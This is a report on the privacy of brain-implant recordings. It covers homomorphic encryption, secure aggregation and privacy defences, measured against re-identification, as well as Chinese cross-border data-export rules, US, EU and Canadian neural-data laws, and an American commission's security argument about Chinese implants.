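Ordinary encryption doesn't restrict the company that holds the key, because it must unscramble the recordings to decode them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with scrambled data and return a scrambled answer that only the patient's device can read. *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026) applies this to recognising people from EEG. These calculations are usually far slower than ordinary ones, a serious drawback for a glove that must respond within about a second. They are better suited to analysing stored recordings, where a delay matters less.

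Someone could also copy encrypted recordings today and wait for a way to break the encryption, such as a quantum computer. Bagley and colleagues recommend newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Encryption cannot, however, stop future decoders from extracting more information from readable recordings. Bagley and colleagues cite a study that identified more than 50 kinds of mental process from brain scans archived for unrelated research. A hospital deciding how long to keep recordings should therefore consider what software might decode from them by the end of that period.

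Hospitals can train a shared decoder by exchanging only changes to its settings. They can hide their individual changes from the coordinator with a method called secure aggregation. Suppose hospital A's change to one setting is 3 and hospital B's is 5. They agree on a secret random number, 40. A adds it and sends 43, while B subtracts it and sends −35. The coordinator adds the two numbers and gets the correct total, 8, without learning either hospital's change.

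This works best with many patients. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own change from the total to find the other's. If a hospital has only one implant patient, its change comes entirely from that person's brain data. None of the studies here measured how much accuracy or time an implant's decoder would lose with this kind of training.

**Adding noise.** Differential privacy adds random noise so that including or excluding one record makes little difference to the result. A number called ε sets how much difference is acceptable, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. In the simplest version:

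**noise scale = largest change one record could cause ÷ ε**

Muhaimin and Nagarajan tried adding noise to the covariance matrices of nine people. The largest possible change was 44, while a typical entry in a matrix was about 1/22. With ε set to 1, the noise would be nearly 1,000 times as large as a typical entry, and with ε set to 10, it would still be nearly 100 times as large. The decoder became almost useless, and the software could still identify people at two to three times the rate expected by chance.

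They had more success with a method that adds no noise. It adjusts each person's recordings so that their average covariance matrix, and the spread around that average, resemble everyone else's.

| Defence | People identified correctly | Movements decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, 9 people | 90.8% before, 15.6% after | 71.9% before, 64.9% after (chance 25%) |
| Adjustment, 54 people | 90.8% before, 9.9% after | 65.1% before, 63.0% after (chance 50%) |
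| Added noise, 9 people | 90.8% before, 21.7–34.2% after | 71.9% before, 29–36% after (chance 25%) |

The adjustment appears to reduce the decoder's performance much less for the group of 54, but chance accuracy was higher in that test. In both groups, the decoder lost about a seventh of its advantage over guessing. A patient might notice that loss every day, so it makes more sense to adjust copies for sharing and leave the patient's own decoder alone.

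The adjustment also protects only against software that uses covariance matrices. A neural network that worked directly from the adjusted signals still identified the nine people 83.3 percent of the time and the 54 people 38.1 percent of the time. A hospital that tested its recordings only with covariance-based software could wrongly conclude that they were anonymous.

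## Judging data and devices that cross borders

If a hospital cannot anonymize its implant recordings, it must treat sending them to a foreign laboratory as an export of personal information. When a Chinese company sells implants abroad, data may flow from foreign patients to China. Two hypothetical cases show how the rules work. In one, Huashan Hospital sends recordings to a university in France or California. In the other, Neuracle offers NEO to patients in those places.

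### Sending Chinese patients' data abroad

The PIPL applies to Huashan from the start. Under Article 39, the hospital must tell each patient who the foreign recipient is, what the recipient will do with the data and how to exercise their rights against it. The hospital must also get the patient's separate consent to the transfer. A trial form that mentions only "research partners" would not be enough. The usual impact assessment is also required.

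The data handler then needs one of three export routes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) base the choice mainly on how many people's data it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| Route | When it applies to sensitive data | What the handler does |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | 10,000 people or more, any "important data", or any personal data from an operator of critical infrastructure | Applies to the national regulator, whose approval lasts three years |
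| Standard contract | Fewer than 10,000 people | Signs the government's template with the recipient and files it |
| Certification | Fewer than 10,000 people | Has an approved body certify the transfers |

A hospital that exported recordings from all of the roughly 120 long-term implant patients reported by Yicai Global would still be far below 10,000 people, so it could choose between a contract and certification. As with the advice on data protection officers, only the number of people matters, not how much data the handler holds on each.

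Handlers can export ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people without using any of the three routes. That exemption excludes sensitive information, so exporting even one NEO patient's recordings would require a contract or certification. Another exemption covers emergencies, such as when a patient collapses on holiday and foreign doctors need the implant's records. Research data that contains no personal information or important data is also exempt, which gives hospitals a reason to call their recordings anonymous.

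Arnold & Porter's *China Clarifies Requirements on Personal Information Protection Certification* (2025) explains that the rules for the certification route took effect only on 1 January 2026. Two days earlier, the regulator had published a list of three certification bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration released list of professional certification bodies*. The contract is probably simpler for a single research project, and it lets patients enforce some of its terms directly against the foreign recipient.

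Keeping the files in Shanghai doesn't avoid these rules, because Chinese regulators also count remote access from abroad as an export. The NEO trial's dataset is on Zenodo, which runs on the servers of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Uploading recordings that were only de-identified would therefore probably count as an export. The depositors may have used one of the routes or concluded that the recordings were anonymous, but they do not appear to have published which.

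The foreign university also has to follow its own country's law, so the patients' protection depends partly on where the university is. EU data protection law would bind a French university even though the patients live in China, and sending the data back to Shanghai would be another export under EU rules. California's consumer privacy law protects only California residents, so it would not cover Huashan's patients. If the partner were in California, the Chinese contract could be their main protection, and the patients would have to enforce it from China.

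### When recordings count as "important data"

Important data is information that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if someone leaked or misused it. If officials put implant recordings in this category, the hospital would need a security assessment to send even one patient's recordings abroad, and the national regulator could refuse the transfer. A handler does not have to declare data as important unless the authorities have told it that the data is important or published a description that fits. Huashan could therefore start with the contract route, but a new notice or list could mean it needs a security assessment.

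Beijing shows how unpredictable this could be. In May 2026 the city issued a "negative list" of data that still needs one of the three routes. Companies can export other data in the listed industries once officials accept a filing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026) names medical devices among four industries added to the list, which now covers the whole city.

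Beijing's list sets lenient thresholds for exporting data on people in medical device trials. A company needs a contract or certification once it exports data on 10,000 participants, and a security assessment at 50,000. Below 10,000, the data appears to be off the list. If so, NeuCyber, which helped develop Beinao-1, could send recordings from its few dozen patients abroad with a filing, although it would still need their consent. Under Beijing's management measures, district officials have ten working days to review the filing, and city departments then have another ten for a joint review.

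The same list also treats research data as important, however few people it concerns, if it comes from designing, making or running devices and bears on the industry's core competitiveness. Recordings used to design a speech decoder might well qualify, since China has named BCIs a "future industry". The same few dozen patients' recordings could therefore need none of the three routes or the strictest one, depending on whether officials regard them as patient records or industrial secrets.

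A decoder trained on recordings pooled from many patients might be harder to export than the recordings themselves. It probably reveals less about any one patient, but it is closer to the company's core technology, and China's technology export controls could also apply to it.

The medical section of Beijing's list covers companies that work with Class II and III devices, so a hospital may have to follow the national rules while its commercial partner follows the local ones. Shanghai's list also applies to the whole city, but data from any industry not on it falls under the national rules, so Huashan would have to check whether its field is included. National standards may eventually settle some of these questions. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) reports that the government will write standards for identifying important data in several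 industries, including pharmaceuticals.

### Selling a Chinese implant abroad

The NMPA's approval does not let Neuracle sell NEO in other countries. The company would need certification under the EU's medical device rules to sell it in France, and approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States. Some countries also require proof that a device is legally on sale in its home country. New Chinese rules have governed the certificates that provide this proof since May 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Regulations on the Management of Export Sales Certificates for Medical Devices Released* (2025).

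The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to Neuracle even if it had no office in Europe, because it would be offering a product to people there. The company would need a lawful basis for using the data, a risk assessment and usually a representative in the EU. It would also need safeguards before sending any recordings to China, since the EU has not recognised Chinese data protection as equivalent to its own.

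Remote maintenance could trigger that last requirement. In 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data was adequately protected when staff in China accessed it remotely. The regulator did not find that the Chinese government had taken any data, and TikTok appealed. If Neuracle's engineers in Shanghai could open a French patient's recordings to repair a decoder, Neuracle would also have to show that the recordings were adequately protected.

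This arrangement would be fairly easy under China's export rules. A company may process foreign data in China and send it back without using any of the three routes, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. Retraining a French patient's decoder on his own recordings would meet that condition. Starting from a decoder trained on Chinese patients' pooled recordings might not, because the law does not settle whether such a decoder still contains their personal information.

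While the recordings were in China, the PIPL would protect the French patient too, since it applies to processing there whatever the person's nationality. The Chinese state's powers to demand data would also apply. Neuracle could avoid most of these complications by decoding on a computer in the patient's home and keeping maintenance files in Europe, but pooling European and Chinese recordings would then be harder.

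### What the foreign rules cover

The table includes privacy laws, one national security rule, and two rules that do not currently create binding duties.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | What they cover | Main gap for implant patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state neural-data laws | In force in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana | Mostly consumers' data from measurements of the nervous system | Exemptions for much medical data |
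| MIND Act | Proposed | A federal study of how to protect neural data | No immediate rights for patients |
| US limits on bulk data transfers | In force since April 2025 | Transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries | Small groups of patients fall below the thresholds |
| GDPR | In force | All neural data about an identifiable person | Extra protection depends on how someone uses the data |
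| Canada's federal privacy law | In force, with neural data on the regulator's list of sensitive information since February 2026 | Personal information in commercial use | No separate neural-data statute |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Agreed by member states in November 2025 | Neural data and other data that can reveal mental states | Not binding |

**American states.** If a Los Angeles hospital implanted NEO, the hospital's medical records would fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law that binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors. California's consumer privacy law exempts such records. If a patient authorises the hospital to give recordings to a company running a trial, HIPAA usually doesn't restrict what the company does with them.

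California's consumer law might then apply, but mainly to businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million or data on at least 100,000 consumers or households. A start-up with 50 implant patients could escape both laws. California's medical privacy law and federal consumer protection rules might still apply. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, and that its rule on reporting breaches of health data is also likely to apply.

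*When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says HIPAA generally does not apply to neural data because most of it comes from consumer devices. It cites Meta and Neuralink as examples, but Neuralink is a poor one because its implants are in clinical trials, where hospitals do have HIPAA duties. For implants, the more relevant gap in protection occurs when data leaves the hospital.

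New bills would not necessarily close this gap. The law firm Cooley (2026) counted nine neural-data bills in six states in the first six weeks of the year. One Illinois bill would give companies 30 days to delete a person's neural data after that person withdrew consent, and would require the companies to pass the deletion instruction on to anyone they had given the data to. It exempts licensed health facilities and clinicians who use a neural device for medical purposes. Another Illinois bill would generally stop health insurers from using neural data to set premiums or decide whom to cover, which addresses one of the concerns about NEO more directly.

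Some legislators want to ban certain uses outright, but in September 2026 California's governor vetoed a ban on selling location, biometric and other sensitive data, calling it "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

California defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". According to Deeth Williams Wall, a Canadian law firm, a World Economic Forum group objects that companies can also infer mental states from other data, such as changes in heart rate. A company that inferred from a person's pulse that they were stressed would not be handling neural data under California's definition.

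Implants make this boundary between neural data and nonneural information harder to apply. A decoded sentence should count as neural data because it comes from measurements of the brain, even though the language model supplies some of the words from patterns in its training text. The model would have had nothing to complete without the patient's signals, so a company would have a weak argument that those words came from nonneural information. It would have a stronger case for excluding a record of what the patient bought online using the implant.

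The other states' laws have different limits. Colorado protects neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, so grasp signals used only to run a glove might not be protected. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, which includes the brain but not the nerves in the wrist. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) finds that newer bills also differ on whether they include inferences from behaviour.

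The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators announced in September 2025, would not settle these definitions by itself. According to CSIS, it would direct the FTC to report within a year on gaps in existing law and what further powers the agency needs. The White House science office would write guidance on how federal agencies may use neural data. Patients would gain new rights only if Congress or the FTC acted on that report.

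A Justice Department rule already limits bulk transfers of Americans' data to China, but it deals with national security and gives patients no rights over their data. It bans some transfers and allows others only with security measures. The rule covers health data on more than 10,000 people, or biometric identifiers from more than 1,000, even if the sender has removed names or encrypted the files. If Neuracle's American subsidiary had 120 patients, it could send their health data to Shanghai without reaching the threshold. The rule exempts some medical research regulated by the FDA.

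China and the United States both set a threshold of 10,000 people for health data. Below it, a Chinese exporter still needs a contract or certification, while the American rule imposes no requirements.

**Europe and Canada.** CSIS says neural data qualifies for special protection under the GDPR as health or biometric data. Chatellier, writing for the French regulator's research arm, says it is health data in medical care and biometric data when someone uses it to identify a person, but its status is uncertain in a classroom or video game. NEO's recordings would clearly qualify as health data. A gaming headset might collect similar signals without the same protection, a weakness Chinese law shares.

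Chatellier also reports that the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection, has doubts about whether people can give informed consent to technology this complex. He does not conclude that Europe needs new rights. Researchers for the European Parliament thought existing human rights law could be adequate, and warned that new rights might restrict existing ones while courts worked out what the new ones meant.

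Canada's privacy commissioner treats neural data as biometric information and now lists it as generally sensitive. A company selling headsets therefore has less room to argue that its data isn't sensitive than it would in Europe or China. This is guidance on an existing law, so a court could still disagree.

**UNESCO's recommendation** has the broadest definition, covering neural data, "indirect neural data" and any other data that allows someone to infer mental states. That would include the pulse readings that California leaves out and, taken literally, could also include much of a person's browsing history. The recommendation encourages governments to make privacy features the default, set cybersecurity standards and restrict the use of neurotechnology for marketing and politics. China is a member of UNESCO, but the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

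Chile has gone further by protecting brain activity in its constitution. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. The court was enforcing Chile's neural-data rules against a foreign company, though the case did not involve China or an implant.

### The American security argument

The fullest official argument that China's progress is a threat is in the NSCEB staff paper of September 2026. It followed an April meeting at which the commission asked experts from industry, venture capital, universities and government what was holding American BCIs back. Many of these experts presumably stood to gain from faster approvals and more public money.

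The staff argue that whoever leads in BCIs will have an advantage in medicine, the economy and defence. Soldiers might use them to control swarms of drones, and companies could train new AI models on brain data. If China pulls ahead, it could set the technology's ethical norms and gain access to sensitive data.

The defence argument is mostly about what might happen. On drones, the paper cites a 2019 magazine article and a blog post about the laws of war, neither of which shows that an army has such a system ready for use. The argument about AI also has little support. Pooled recordings can help train decoders, as INSIDE's work suggests, but the paper gives no example of a general AI model that improved by learning from brain data.

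Some of the evidence that America is falling behind is a poor fit too. The paper says new treatments for neurological conditions have a 5.9 percent chance of approval and take 11.1 years on average, but the study it cites covers drug development, not implants. Better evidence is that the United States has no implanted BCI on general sale. The paper also says government funding for the main American brain research programme has halved in three years.

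Most of the commission's recommendations concern speed and coordination:

- a national office to coordinate biotechnology policy
- a large research programme to help engineers design more durable implants
- easier access to shared biological data, including brain recordings
- simpler approval and clearer guidance on what evidence the FDA expects
- faster trials, with one ethics board reviewing a study at several hospitals
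- faster Medicare coverage, perhaps within two months of approval instead of a year

None of these would give patients more control over their recordings. Replacing several ethics reviews with one would save time, but fewer people would examine a trial's plans for the data. In its press release, the commission describes the aim as ensuring that the United States leads the world in BCIs, and its chair, Senator Todd Young, told Bettelheim that China was moving faster on strategic technologies.

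No Chinese official or researcher appears to have replied to the paper directly. In 2023, during a dispute over TikTok, the foreign ministry answered the broader accusation by saying that the government had never asked companies to hand over data held abroad in violation of local law and never would, an assurance outsiders cannot check. Wang Yuxin has proposed a UN convention on neural data, which is a more cooperative approach than the commission's, but she was not responding to it.

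Chinese state media also describe brain data as an economic resource. An article in Science and Technology Daily calls it a rich new "mine" for the digital age, while warning about privacy and security.

### How far the risk is specific to China

The argument for treating Chinese implants as a special risk is based on state powers and rivalry. No public evidence shows that Chinese authorities have obtained recordings from a brain implant or that a Chinese implant company has misused them. The disputed allegation against BrainCo concerns headsets, not implants.

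Governments can still reasonably act before anyone proves misuse, and Europe has done so against the United States. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to America, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) reflects a similar distrust of foreign governments. Under Article 41, a hospital may not give personal data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without approval from Chinese authorities.

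An American company can challenge a government demand for data before an independent court, although secrecy orders may prevent it from telling the patient. A Chinese company has much less chance of resisting a security agency. This difference would matter a great deal to a diplomat or dissident with a speech implant, but much less to someone using NEO to hold a cup.

*Neurotechnology and international security* (2023), which predicted that China would probably adopt BCIs earlier, warned of privacy risks for people who use technology developed by foreign actors. Those risks would apply both to an American patient with a Chinese implant and to a Chinese patient with an American one.

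American implants also have most of the ordinary privacy gaps, including weak consent forms, unclear ownership, and decoders trained on pooled data that remain after a patient's recordings are deleted. A patient who depends on an American device would find it just as hard to refuse new terms.

The maker's nationality is only part of an implant's privacy risk. It matters most if the company can read the recordings or store them where its government can demand them. A Chinese implant that decodes everything on the patient's own computer and sends nothing to the company could expose less data than an American one that uploads its recordings to the cloud.
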